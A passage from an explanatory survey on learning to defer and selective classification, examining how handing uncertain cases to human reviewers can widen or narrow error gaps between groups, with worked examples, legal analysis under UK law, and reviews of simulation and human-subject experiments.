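Suppose that a designer using learning to defer adds a fee f for each deferral, to cover the moderator's time, and that the moderator's loss is the same number a on every case. Each deferred case then adds a + f to the objective. If c equals a + f, the two objectives are identical. Madras and colleagues proved this as a theorem, which states that ordinary abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is constant.

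If the loss is the chance of a mistake, a deferral penalty of 0.3 suits a moderator who gets 30% of every kind of post wrong and whose time isn't counted. It also suits a moderator who never makes mistakes but whose time on each post counts as 0.3 mistakes. It doesn't suit a moderator who is excellent at spotting threats but poor at reading African American English (AAE), because that moderator's error rate depends on the kind of post.

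Equal reliability on every case is a stronger assumption than the fair-decider assumption. It implies that the human has the same error rates for every group, but a human with the same error rates for every group could still be much worse at judging sarcasm than threats. A model trained with a fixed penalty would then defer too many cases of sarcasm to the human.

### The most accurate rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out which cases a system should defer if the only aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. The model should defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess:

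defer if P(human is right | x) ≥ P(model's best guess is right | x),

where x is everything the model can see about the case. Suppose the filter is 70% sure that each of two posts is harmless. One is in a dialect that the moderator reads correctly 60% of the time, and the other is political satire, which the moderator reads correctly 85% of the time. The filter should keep the dialect post and defer the satire. Ordinary abstention would treat the two posts alike because the filter's confidence is the same.

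The rule needs an estimate of how often the human is right. If that estimate comes from labels that the same moderators produced, the rule will defer everything to them.

The rule does not refer to groups, but it can lead to very different treatment of them. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while the model is too simple to do well on both groups at once. The most accurate arrangement is to send everyone in the larger group to the expert and train the model on the smaller group alone, so any errors fall on the smaller group.

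Both papers include experiments with simulated decision makers, but arithmetic alone is enough to show how deferral can widen a gap.

### How a fair human can widen the gap

Take the harmless posts from one group. Let k be the share of them that the model keeps, m the share of those kept posts that it wrongly removes, and h the share of the deferred ones that the human wrongly removes. Out of N harmless posts, the model keeps kN and wrongly removes m × kN. The human gets the other (1 − k)N and wrongly removes h × (1 − k)N. Adding the mistakes and dividing by N gives the group's false positive rate:

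k × m + (1 − k) × h.

Here h is the human's error rate on deferred posts only. These are usually the hard ones, so a moderator who does well on a random sample of posts may do much worse on them.

Without the human, the model would have decided the deferred posts too, with some error rate d. Deferral therefore lowers the group's false positive rate by

(1 − k) × (d − h),

which is the share of posts deferred multiplied by how much better the human is on them. The gap between two groups narrows only if the group that starts with more errors gains more from deferral. A fair human has the same h for both groups, but k and d can still differ.

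Suppose there are 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups. For group A, the model classifies 800 posts itself and wrongly removes 5% of them (40 posts). It defers the other 200, of which it would have wrongly removed 40% (80 posts). For group B, it classifies 900 itself and wrongly removes 15% of them (135 posts). It defers the other 100, of which it would also have wrongly removed 40% (40 posts). The table shows the final false positive rates when different deciders handle the deferred posts.

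| Who decides the deferred posts | Group A | Group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 12% | 17.5% | 5.5 points |
| A human with 10% error on both groups | 6% | 14.5% | 8.5 points |
| A human who never errs | 4% | 13.5% | 9.5 points |
| A human with 30% error on A and 10% on B | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |

The human with 10% error on both groups is fair and much more accurate than the model. Both groups benefit, but the gap widens from 5.5 to 8.5 points because group A has twice as many posts deferred. A fair human with a lower error rate would widen the gap further. The gap would stay at 5.5 points only if a fair human erred on 40% of both groups' posts, which is no better than the model.

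The human in the last row is three times as likely to misjudge a harmless post from group A as one from group B, yet the gap still shrinks to 4.5 points. So a fair human is neither necessary nor sufficient for deferral to shrink the gap.

The biased human wrongly removes 40 more posts from group A than the fair human does, and no fewer from group B. Anyone who judged the two systems by the gap alone would still prefer the one with the biased human, so it makes sense to report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

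Deferring more of group B's posts would help the group. Suppose that, of the posts the model kept, the 200 with the lowest model confidence contain 80 of its 135 mistakes. If the model deferred those as well, the human with 10% error would make 30 mistakes on 300 posts, and the model would make 55 on the remaining 700. Group B's error rate would fall to 8.5%, and the gap to 2.5 percentage points. This only works if the model's mistakes are concentrated among the posts where its confidence is lower.

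### Other ways in which fair parts make an unfair whole

Deferral can widen the gap between groups even when the model and the human are equally accurate and both treat the groups identically. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives a small example, which is easiest to picture as loan applicants who would all repay. The model and the human each approve half of each group. In the first group, the model approves exactly the applicants whom the human would reject. In the second group, they approve the same applicants.

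A system that always picks the decider who is right will approve everyone in the first group and half of the second, so the gap goes from zero to 50 points. No combination of these two deciders can be both fair and more than 50% accurate, because none can raise the second group above half. Nobody is worse off than before, so a lender might reasonably accept the gap for now and look for a reviewer who makes different mistakes about the second group.

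Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) had already shown, for algorithms in general, that combining components that are fair in isolation does not necessarily produce a fair system. It also showed that a careful designer can build a fair system from components that seem unfair.

Something similar can happen when people see the model's advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) assume that the combination's error on each type of case falls between the human's and the model's. They prove that if the combination is more accurate on average than either alone, it does no better than the unaided human on at least one type of case. If it beat the human on every type, the model would be at least as accurate as the combination on every type, so the combination could not be more accurate on average than the model alone.

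They also give an invented example with three equally common types of case, in which a larger number means a larger error:

| | Human alone | Model alone | Human using the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The combination has the lowest average error but also the widest gap between its best and worst types, at just under 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the human and 0.83 for the model. This cannot happen if the human is better on one of those two types and the model is better on the other. In the example, the model is better on both. The increase is tiny, so the example shows that the problem is possible but not that it is serious.

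The assumption fits narrow types of case better than whole demographic groups, because a group contains many kinds of case. A system that sends each case to the better decider can outperform either decider alone for the group, as happened with the first group of loan applicants.

Fair components can combine into an unfair system, so training a fair model first and adding a deferral rule later isn't enough. Charusaie and Samadi derive the most accurate system that also keeps the groups' selection rates close together. It has a different cut-off for each group, and its decision to defer depends partly on how likely the human is to approve. If a group's approval rate is too low, the system becomes more likely to send an applicant from that group to a human who is expected to approve. This is mathematically optimal, but it means choosing who decides partly by what they are likely to decide, which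 many people would find hard to accept in a bank and even harder in a court.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The worked example assumed that the model deferred fewer of the posts from the group it treated worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar pattern is common in models trained on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text that contain misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, a model learns to recognise fluid around the lung partly by the chest tube that doctors use to drain it. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed and untreated.

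They divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the misleading cue, and made the models abstain on more and more of the cases they were least sure about. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets, but the results for the worst-off group varied:

- In a dataset of celebrity photos, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy for the worst group fell.
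- In the X-rays, a set of bird photos and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In a dataset of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% by the time the model was abstaining on half of all cases, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it still answers if its high-confidence answers are less accurate than its low-confidence ones. Suppose a model gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right. It gets 10 right out of 40 high-confidence cases, and 30 right out of 60 low-confidence cases. If it abstains on the 60 low-confidence cases, its accuracy drops from 40% on all the cases to 25% on those it still answers.

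Jones and colleagues analyse this using margins. A case's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins nearest zero. Suppose a group's margins are symmetrically distributed and meet a mild condition on shape, as bell curves do. Jones and colleagues prove that abstaining more then always raises the group's accuracy on the remaining cases if its accuracy before any abstention was above 50%, and always lowers it if that was below 50%.

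A group can also fall further behind while its own accuracy improves. To measure this, they compared each model with an imaginary one that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-off group. They also proved that a model with above 50% accuracy for every group can match the imaginary one only if borderline cases are common enough in the worst-off group. If the model errs on 30% of that group and 10% of everyone else, borderline cases must be at least three times as common in that group as among everyone else. In the worked example above, group B had almost one and a half times group A's error rate but only half as many deferred posts.

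These results cover only the cases the model keeps, so they can make deferral look worse than it is. In the example with 100 cases, a human who got all 60 deferred cases right would raise the group's final accuracy from 40% to 70%, even though the model's accuracy on the cases it kept fell to 25%. A human who got half of the deferred cases right would leave the final accuracy at 40%. Jones and colleagues say they studied only accuracy and left the downsides of abstention to later work.

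Their remedy is to first train the model with a method called group DRO, which minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst, and then let it abstain. With these models, abstaining consistently helped the worst-off group, at a rate close to that of the imaginary comparison model. The method requires a group label for every training example, which developers often don't have.

### Abstaining without widening disparities

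*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method for use on an already trained model. The designer chooses what share of each group's cases the model should decide, such as 90% for every group, or less for a group that should get more human attention. The method then searches for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those cases while selecting the same proportion of each group.

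The best rule gives each group its own cut-off between yes and no and its own band of scores in which the model abstains. Setting these requires only the model's scores and some unlabelled examples from each group, because abstention rates and selection rates do not depend on the right answers. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each of two groups, the paper's bound implies at least a 95% probability that the share of cases decided would be within about 2.4 percentage points of the target for both groups. This holds even if the original model is poor, although its mistakes will remain.

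They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, and on 1,000 German credit records, with sex as the protected characteristic in both. Requiring equal selection rates usually lowers accuracy somewhat. A moderate amount of abstention was enough to recover the lost accuracy in the census data, as was abstaining on 1% of cases in the credit data, though results on such a small dataset varied a lot.

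Schreuder and Chzhen state that they assume people will handle the deferred cases accurately and fairly, and they warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption. The equal selection rates apply only to the model's own decisions. Suppose the model decides 80% of each group's loan applications and approves 40% of those. If a loan officer approves 60% of the remaining applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B, the final approval rates are 44% and 36%.

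So following the method and sending more of a disadvantaged group's cases to people is good only if those people treat the group well. The method also equalises selection rates, not error rates, so wrongful rejections may still be more common in one group.

### Whether withholding a prediction is unlawful

Jones and colleagues worry about groups for which the model is confident but wrong, because those mistakes never reach a human. Others worry that some groups are sent to humans too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that models that abstain when their confidence is low do so disproportionately for small subgroups, and that existing methods tend to miss this because they check fairness only for broad groups. Both problems occur, but for different reasons. A misleading cue can make a model confidently wrong, while a lack of data tends to make it unsure.

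Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100% chance and 1 when it gives both outcomes a 50% chance. A lender with an entropy limit of 0.9 would hide predictions with a probability between about 32% and 68% from its loan officers.

They think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Courts have generally required a very close link between the criterion and the characteristic, such as the link between pregnancy and being female, but entropy depends on many things besides group membership.

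Indirect discrimination, under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, is the more serious risk. It involves three questions:

1. Is there a provision, criterion or practice that applies to everyone? The entropy limit is one.
2. Does it put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage? Sargeant and colleagues argue that it does if those people are more likely to get uncertain predictions. They will wait longer for manual review, and their applications will depend more on which loan officer they happen to get.
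3. Is it a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim? Reducing wrongful rejections is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that unaided officers really do make fewer mistakes on these cases, and that no less discriminatory alternative would work.

The alternatives listed are recalibrating the model, using different limits for different groups, and selective friction. Group-specific limits may create a legal problem because they explicitly use the protected characteristic, and the law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination.

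On legal grounds, Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, which marks uncertain predictions with a yellow flag, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer loses no information. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions. An officer could ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to reject someone the model had tentatively approved. If officers did this more often to applicants from one group, the flag would harm the people it was meant to protect.

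They compare it with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score at sentencing if it came with written warnings about its limits. Critics doubted the warnings would make judges sceptical, partly because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools.

The argument about indirect discrimination is plausible, but the claim of disadvantage is its weakest point. In the worked example, group A had more posts deferred and benefited more, because the human was better than the model on those posts. A lender could say the same about applicants it sends to a skilled officer. Delay is a disadvantage either way, but whether the decisions themselves are worse depends on how the model's error rate compares with the human's on the deferred cases. Few organisations measure that difference, and the lender would have to justify its practice.

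*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer on people it would prefer not to serve. A loan applicant stuck in manual review for weeks may give up without the lender ever formally rejecting them.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The breach did not depend on proof that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a police force that withheld uncertain risk scores would be wise to check which groups' scores it was withholding.

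UK data protection law, by contrast, gives organisations an incentive to add human reviewers. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most solely automated decisions by default, but they must let people contest them and obtain human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if the decision already had "meaningful human involvement". A lender can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer, but a discrimination claim becomes more likely if that reviewer's overrides disadvantage a protected group.

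## Simulations with fair and biased experts

Few datasets contain the human decisions required for learning to defer, so most researchers simulate the human expert. They write a program that makes mistakes at a chosen rate, with extra mistakes for one group if they want a biased expert, and train a deferral system to work with it. This lets them change the expert's bias while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real moderator or judge.

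### Accurate, biased and inconsistent decision makers

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on two datasets. COMPAS, named after a risk-scoring tool for courts, covers about 11,000 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether each would reoffend. Heritage Health covers about 67,000 patients, and the task was to predict whether each scored above zero on the Charlson Index, a measure of serious illness. The researchers compared Black defendants with all others, and patients over 70 with younger ones.

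The simulated decision makers were small neural networks, like the model itself, but each received a piece of information that the model lacked. For patients, this was the main medical condition. For defendants, it was whether they went on to reoffend violently, which gives away the answer in every case where they did. With this help, the decision maker's error rate was 24% on COMPAS, against 29% for the model, and 16% on Heritage Health, against 21%. There were three versions:

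- The accurate decision maker learned to make as few mistakes as possible, without regard to fairness.
- The highly biased one learned with the fairness penalty reversed, so it scored better when its error rates differed more between the groups.
- For the inconsistent one, the researchers flipped about 30% of the decisions on defendants younger than average, or on male patients. This made it less accurate overall than the model.

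The trained system adjusted to each of the three decision makers, which ordinary abstention can't do. Across more than 1,000 settings on COMPAS, it usually deferred fewer than 20% of cases to the highly biased decision maker, many fewer than to the accurate one. It also deferred at different rates for Black and other defendants, which partly offset the bias.

With the accurate decision maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and error-rate gaps than abstention did. The benefit was mostly in fairness and was largest when the system deferred often. With the inconsistent decision maker, the system deferred more often on older defendants and female patients, whose cases this decision maker handled well. The best systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision maker alone, and they also had the highest accuracy for whichever subgroup did worst.

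These results are encouraging, but the inconsistent decision maker was unreliable about young defendants when the protected characteristic was race, and about male patients when it was age. The experiment therefore shows that a system can avoid deferring cases that a decision maker is known to judge unreliably, but not that it would do so fairly if the unreliability concerned the protected group. Training can also fail altogether. When Mozannar and Sontag applied their own version of the method to a set of small photographs, it almost never deferred to most of their simulated experts, because the model's loss on its training examples had fallen to nearly zero and keeping every case looked best.

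### A fair expert that doubled the gap

Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment that casts doubt on the idea that an unbiased reviewer is enough. They used the Davidson dataset of about 25,000 tweets and treated its crowd workers' labels as correct. A dialect model sorted the tweets into African American English (AAE) and everything else. They trained a classifier on 60% of the tweets, tested it on 30%, and repeated this with five random splits.

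The simulations used three invented experts. The first is right 90% of the time on both dialects. The second is right 75% of the time on AAE tweets and 90% on the rest, and the third is right 90% of the time on AAE tweets and 75% on the rest. The measure of bias was the false positive gap, which is the share of harmless AAE tweets flagged as hateful or offensive minus the same share for other tweets.

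The classifier alone had a false positive gap of 0.226, or about 23 percentage points. The fair expert had a gap of 0.03, which must be due to chance, since its error rates are equal by design. The estimates are noisy because few AAE tweets in this dataset count as harmless. The researchers then combined the classifier and the expert. A second model estimated how likely the expert was to be right about each tweet, and the tweet went to the expert if that estimate was higher than the classifier's confidence. The combination was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the classifier and 89.8% for the expert, but its false positive gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

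The paper's only explanation is that fair components can combine into an unfair system, which describes the problem but not its cause. The expert was equally good at both dialects, so the difference must come from which tweets the system deferred and how badly the classifier would have handled them.

This may be because annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in this dataset offensive or hateful. A classifier trained on those labels can be confident that a harmless AAE tweet is offensive, so it doesn't pass the tweet to the expert. It is more likely to be unsure about harmless tweets in other dialects, so more of those reach the expert, who clears most of them. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report deferral rates by dialect.

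The invented figures below show how it could work, for 100 harmless tweets of each kind.

| Wrongly flagged | AAE | Other | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| With an expert who is right 90% of the time on both | 48 | 5 | 43 |
| With an expert who is right 90% of the time on AAE and 75% on the rest | 48 | 19 | 29 |

In the middle row, the system defers only 10 of the AAE tweets. The classifier would have flagged 3 of these, and the expert flags 1. The system defers 40 of the other tweets, of which the classifier would have flagged 26 and the expert flags 4. In the last row, the system treats the expert as less reliable on tweets outside AAE, so it defers only 20 of them. The classifier wrongly flags 14 of the 80 it keeps, and the expert flags 5 of the 20. This narrows the gap between the two groups without improving the outcome for any AAE tweet.

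Something like this probably happened in the experiment. With the expert who was less accurate on non-AAE tweets, the gap fell to 0.151, below the classifier's own gap. That expert was still right 90% of the time on AAE tweets, so there is little reason to think the people who wrote them benefited. Overall accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.6%, which fits the idea that the gap narrowed mainly because other people's harmless tweets were misjudged more often.

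The appendix gives the gaps for two other methods. Joint training, the paper's own proposal, trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. The "oracle" is a comparison system with access to each tweet's dialect and the expert's true error rates.

| False positive gap | Fair expert | Expert worse on AAE | Expert worse on other tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
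| Expert alone | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.084 |
| Combined by confidence | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Joint training | 0.294 | 0.37 | 0.231 |
| Oracle | 0.32 | 0.449 | 0.15 |

All nine combinations were more accurate than either the classifier or the expert alone, but seven had a wider gap than the classifier alone, one of them only slightly. The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.06, so small differences mean little. Joint training did clearly better than the confidence method with the fair expert, but worse with the expert who struggled with non-AAE tweets.

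The oracle was given the expert's exact reliability for each dialect, and with the fair expert it still had a gap of 0.32. Better information about the expert doesn't fix the problem if the system uses it only to reduce the total number of mistakes. None of these systems had a fairness penalty like the one in *Predict Responsibly*.

### Choosing among many experts

Platforms have many moderators, and some understand a given dialect better than others. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes a system that gives every expert and the classifier a weight for each post, then decides by weighted vote. Training raises the weights of experts who were right and lowers the weights of those who were wrong.

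The system has two fairer variants. The balanced one counts both dialects equally during training, however many posts each has. The minimax one minimises the loss for whichever dialect is doing worse. The researchers proved that, with two groups, the difference in loss between the groups is never larger under the best minimax solution than under the best ordinary solution.

The test used the Davidson dataset and 20 simulated experts, 15 biased against AAE and 5 against other tweets. Each expert's accuracy was drawn at random between 60% and 100% for its better dialect, and between 60% and that figure for the other. The table shows average accuracy over 100 repetitions, with new experts each time.

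| | All tweets | AAE | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Five experts chosen at random | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Weighted vote | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Weighted vote, balanced | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Weighted vote, minimax | 98% | 97% | 98% |

The minimax system does very well even though three-quarters of its experts are biased against AAE. However, these figures measure accuracy, which can hide false positives, the problem that matters most here. If annotators called 97% of AAE tweets offensive or hateful, as in the portion of the dataset that Xia and colleagues tested, a system that flagged every AAE tweet would be 97% accurate and have a false positive rate of 100%. The table's dialect figures also need some caution, because they don't match the classifier accuracy that the paper reports elsewhere, which is 84% for AAE tweets and 91% for other tweets.

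Voting also looks better in the simulations than it would in practice, because the simulated experts make independent mistakes, whereas real annotators often misread the same posts. The classifier received only about 5% of the weight on each post, so the simulations mostly tested the choice of experts.

Keswani and colleagues then recruited 170 workers on Mechanical Turk to label 1,471 of the tweets, with about ten workers per tweet. The workers agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27). Measured against the original labels, their individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 76% on AAE tweets and 78% on the rest.

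Ninety-two workers were more accurate on non-AAE tweets, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 were more accurate on AAE tweets, by 7.1 points. The paper treats this as evidence that most annotators have uneven abilities, but chance could explain nearly all of the difference. Each worker labelled roughly 43 tweets per dialect, and with so few tweets, someone equally good at both would typically show a difference of about 7 points. A system that learns from these records could easily treat chance differences as differences in skill.

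With real workers, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 76% to 87% on non-AAE tweets and from 80% to 83% on AAE tweets. The accuracy gap stayed at 4 points but now favoured non-AAE tweets. The minimax variant had the same result and the balanced variant had a 6-point gap, though the margins of error are large enough that the true gaps could be much smaller.

A simple majority vote of all the workers who labelled each tweet was right about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the trained system. The version that consults a limited number of experts needed committees of about 60 to match the classifier. No platform will ask 60 people about one post, so it would have to choose a few reviewers based on their past decisions, which requires far more data on each person than this study had.

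### When the reviewers also supply the labels

All these systems learned from labels that someone else had provided, but a company with a new task may have no such labels. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the same people label the training examples and decide the deferred cases. Their example is a company whose employees screen job applicants while a classifier learns from their decisions.

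Suppose a share α of the experts is biased against group B, and the rest are biased against group A. Each expert is always right about the group they favour and guesses about the other, so they are right half the time. At the start, the system knows nothing about the experts and picks one at random for each case. The expected accuracies are

group A: α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0.5

group B: (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0.5.

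Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gap of α − 0.5. If three-quarters of the experts are biased against group B, the system is right 87.5% of the time for group A and 62.5% for group B, a gap of 25 percentage points.

Training does not shift cases towards the experts who are good at judging group B, because the system cannot identify them. It treats the chosen expert's answer as the truth, so that expert always counts as correct and gains weight.

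Suppose there are four experts, three of whom are biased against group B, and all four start with a weight of 0.25. After each case, the chosen expert gains 0.03 and the others lose 0.01 each. If a case from group B goes to the one reliable expert, that expert's weight rises to 0.28 and expected accuracy for group B rises to 64%. If it goes to a biased expert, the reliable expert's weight drops to 0.24 and expected accuracy falls to 62%. The second outcome is three times as likely, so the average expected accuracy after one case is 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 62% = 62.5%, the same as before the case.

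The formal proof covers one such step and gives an average result, so the gap could narrow or widen in any particular run. Under this rule, an expert with an early lead also tends to extend it, because experts with more weight are chosen more often and rewarded each time. It is then largely a matter of luck whether the system ends up relying on a good judge of group B.

The result also depends on asking one expert at a time. With 40 experts, 30 of whom guess about group B, a majority vote of all 40 would be right about 95% of the time, because the guesses mostly cancel out and leave the ten reliable experts to decide the vote. That would cut the gap from 25 points to 5. But the 30 must guess independently for this to work. If they share a misconception, they outvote the ten and the system learns the misconception.

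Keswani and colleagues propose that, before training, the company score how well each expert suits each group of cases. The system then begins with weights proportional to those scores. A moderator who writes in AAE would start with a high weight for AAE posts, as would an engineer for engineering applicants. One version uses the scores only as a starting point, while another phases them out gradually.

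Rough scores leave much of the gap. In the example with α = 0.75, suppose suitable experts get a score of 1 and unsuitable ones 0.2. The starting accuracies are then about 97% for group A and 81% for group B, a gap of 16 points. Training can later identify good experts who were scored too low, but the guarantee requires that accurate experts already hold more than half of the weight for that group.

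The remedy assumes that the company knows which group each case belongs to and roughly who judges that group well. That seems reasonable for engineers and engineering applicants. It seems less reasonable for hate speech, since Sap and colleagues found that Black and white annotators rated AAE posts about equally harshly, and members of the same community often disagree about reclaimed slurs. The paper also suggests scoring experts on a small set of hand-labelled posts. This could work well, but it requires trustworthy labels for those posts, which the company lacked to begin with.

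The researchers tested the method with 40 simulated experts. Thirty were 30 percentage points less accurate on AAE tweets than on others, and the other 10 had the opposite bias. Committees of five random experts were right 87% of the time on one dialect and 66% on the other. When the system had two suitable experts identified for each dialect, the figures were 88% and 72%, so the gap fell from 21 points to 16. Identifying more than two per dialect narrowed the gap further.

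The paper assigns the lower figures to non-AAE tweets, which must be a mistake. Given how the experts were designed, a random committee of five should be right about 66% of the time on AAE tweets and 88% on the rest. The paper therefore appears to have swapped the labels for the two dialects, and the method helped AAE tweets most, as intended.

### Medical images

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* describes PecMan, the most recent of these systems, which is for diagnosis from medical images. PecMan trains a separate model for each group of patients, such as men and women. Another model, called the gate, then selects one or more of these models, a clinician, or both for each image. PecMan needs patients' group labels only during training, which is useful because hospital records can be incomplete.

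The same paper introduces FairHAI, a benchmark with four public datasets. It compares men and women on skin lesions and one set of chest X-rays, white and non-white patients on another set of chest X-rays, and patients up to 55 and over 55 on mammograms. Each system is scored on how well it separates sick from healthy patients, with a deduction for differences between groups, and the score is averaged over every level of clinician involvement.

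| Score after the deduction | Skin lesions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays (sex) | Chest X-rays (race) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to defer with a fairness penalty | 93.6 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Best other rival | 95.6 | 88.6 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| PecMan | 97.2 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 92.2 |

PecMan came first on every dataset, by one to two points. Some of its advantage comes from combining a clinician's opinion with its own models' predictions, which it can do even when a clinician sees every image. That makes it hard to say how much better it is at choosing which cases to hand over.

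The benchmark provides little evidence about biased clinicians because it includes hardly any. Its simulated clinicians are right 98% of the time on skin lesions and 95% on both sets of X-rays, regardless of the patient's group. Only the mammogram clinicians' accuracy differs by group, at 92% for younger patients and 98% for older ones. The clinicians also make mistakes at random, so they are as likely to misread an obvious tumour as a faint one. The paper acknowledges that the simulations omit real clinicians' biases and reactions to AI, and calls for tests with real clinicians.

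### What "fair" means for an invented expert

Nearly all of these simulations have the expert make mistakes at random, which probably overstates how accurate a human would be on deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag's fair expert has a 90% chance of being right on every tweet, including the ones the system defers. A real moderator would presumably do worse on the deferred tweets, perhaps especially for one group, and an overall accuracy rate for each dialect can't represent that.

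In the hate speech simulations, an expert who is "right 90% of the time" agrees with the Davidson labels 90% of the time, so if those labels are biased, the fair expert is too. Suppose annotators wrongly labelled 30 of 100 harmless AAE tweets as offensive, and 5 of 100 harmless tweets in other dialects. An expert who matches the labels 90% of the time for both groups will flag 27 of the 30 mislabelled AAE tweets and 7 of the other 70, or 34 in total, compared with about 14 of the tweets in other dialects. Measured against the labels, the expert's error rate is the same for both groups, but the real gap in how often harmless tweets are flagged is about 20 percentage points.

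Real people's correct judgements can be counted as errors. In the Mechanical Turk study, Keswani and colleagues showed workers each tweet's predicted dialect, which Sap and colleagues had found makes workers less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. A worker who used this information to read a tweet correctly would have been marked wrong whenever the original annotators had misread it, so some of the workers' apparent errors on AAE tweets may have been corrections of the original labels.

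COMPAS avoids this circular reasoning because its labels record what happened later. But they record arrests, not crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely will seem to reoffend more often.

Biased labels can also mislead the deferral rule. A moderator who reads every tweet in the example correctly would be marked wrong on 30 of the 100 harmless AAE tweets and only 5 of the others. A system that learns to defer would then rate the moderator as inaccurate on AAE tweets and send them to someone who makes the same mistakes as the original annotators.

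## Experiments on people who receive only the deferred cases

A simulated expert judges a tweet the same way whatever else is in the queue, and most deferral methods assume that real people do too. Developers usually estimate people's accuracy from simulated decisions or from decisions people made earlier without a machine. They then assume that people will be just as accurate when they receive the same cases in a deferred set, whatever the deferral policy.

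People may well judge cases differently when they receive only the deferred ones. A moderator used to a mixture of posts may start reading them differently if nearly everything in the queue is harmless. The difficulty of the posts, and the knowledge that a filter deferred them, may also affect the moderator's judgement.

### Hard cases and what reviewers know about them

An early test used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Many such photographs contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a model that sorted the photographs and deferred the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. They then asked 198 people to label 80 deferred photographs each. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

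With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they knew to be difficult. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions had less room to raise their accuracy than wrong ones had to lower it.

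These results favour hiding the model's guess from the reviewer. They also show how far human accuracy can fall on deferred cases. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to set the deferral rule, individual volunteers had classified 96% of photographs correctly. The comparison with the experiment's 58.4% is rough, because the experiment used different people and a selection of photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time. But a designer who had assumed 96% accuracy on the deferred photographs would have been badly wrong. When people didn't see a prediction, they correctly classified 66% of the photographs that the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, where the system most needed a human, they were right only 50.5% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

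Deferred cases aren't always hard for people, though. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a system that deferred an image when it predicted that a person would be more reliable. They asked 196 people to identify objects in 20 distorted images each. One group knew that the model had deferred their images, another group got deferred images without being told, and a control group got images drawn at random from the whole test set.

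| | Accuracy | Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated images, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated images, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

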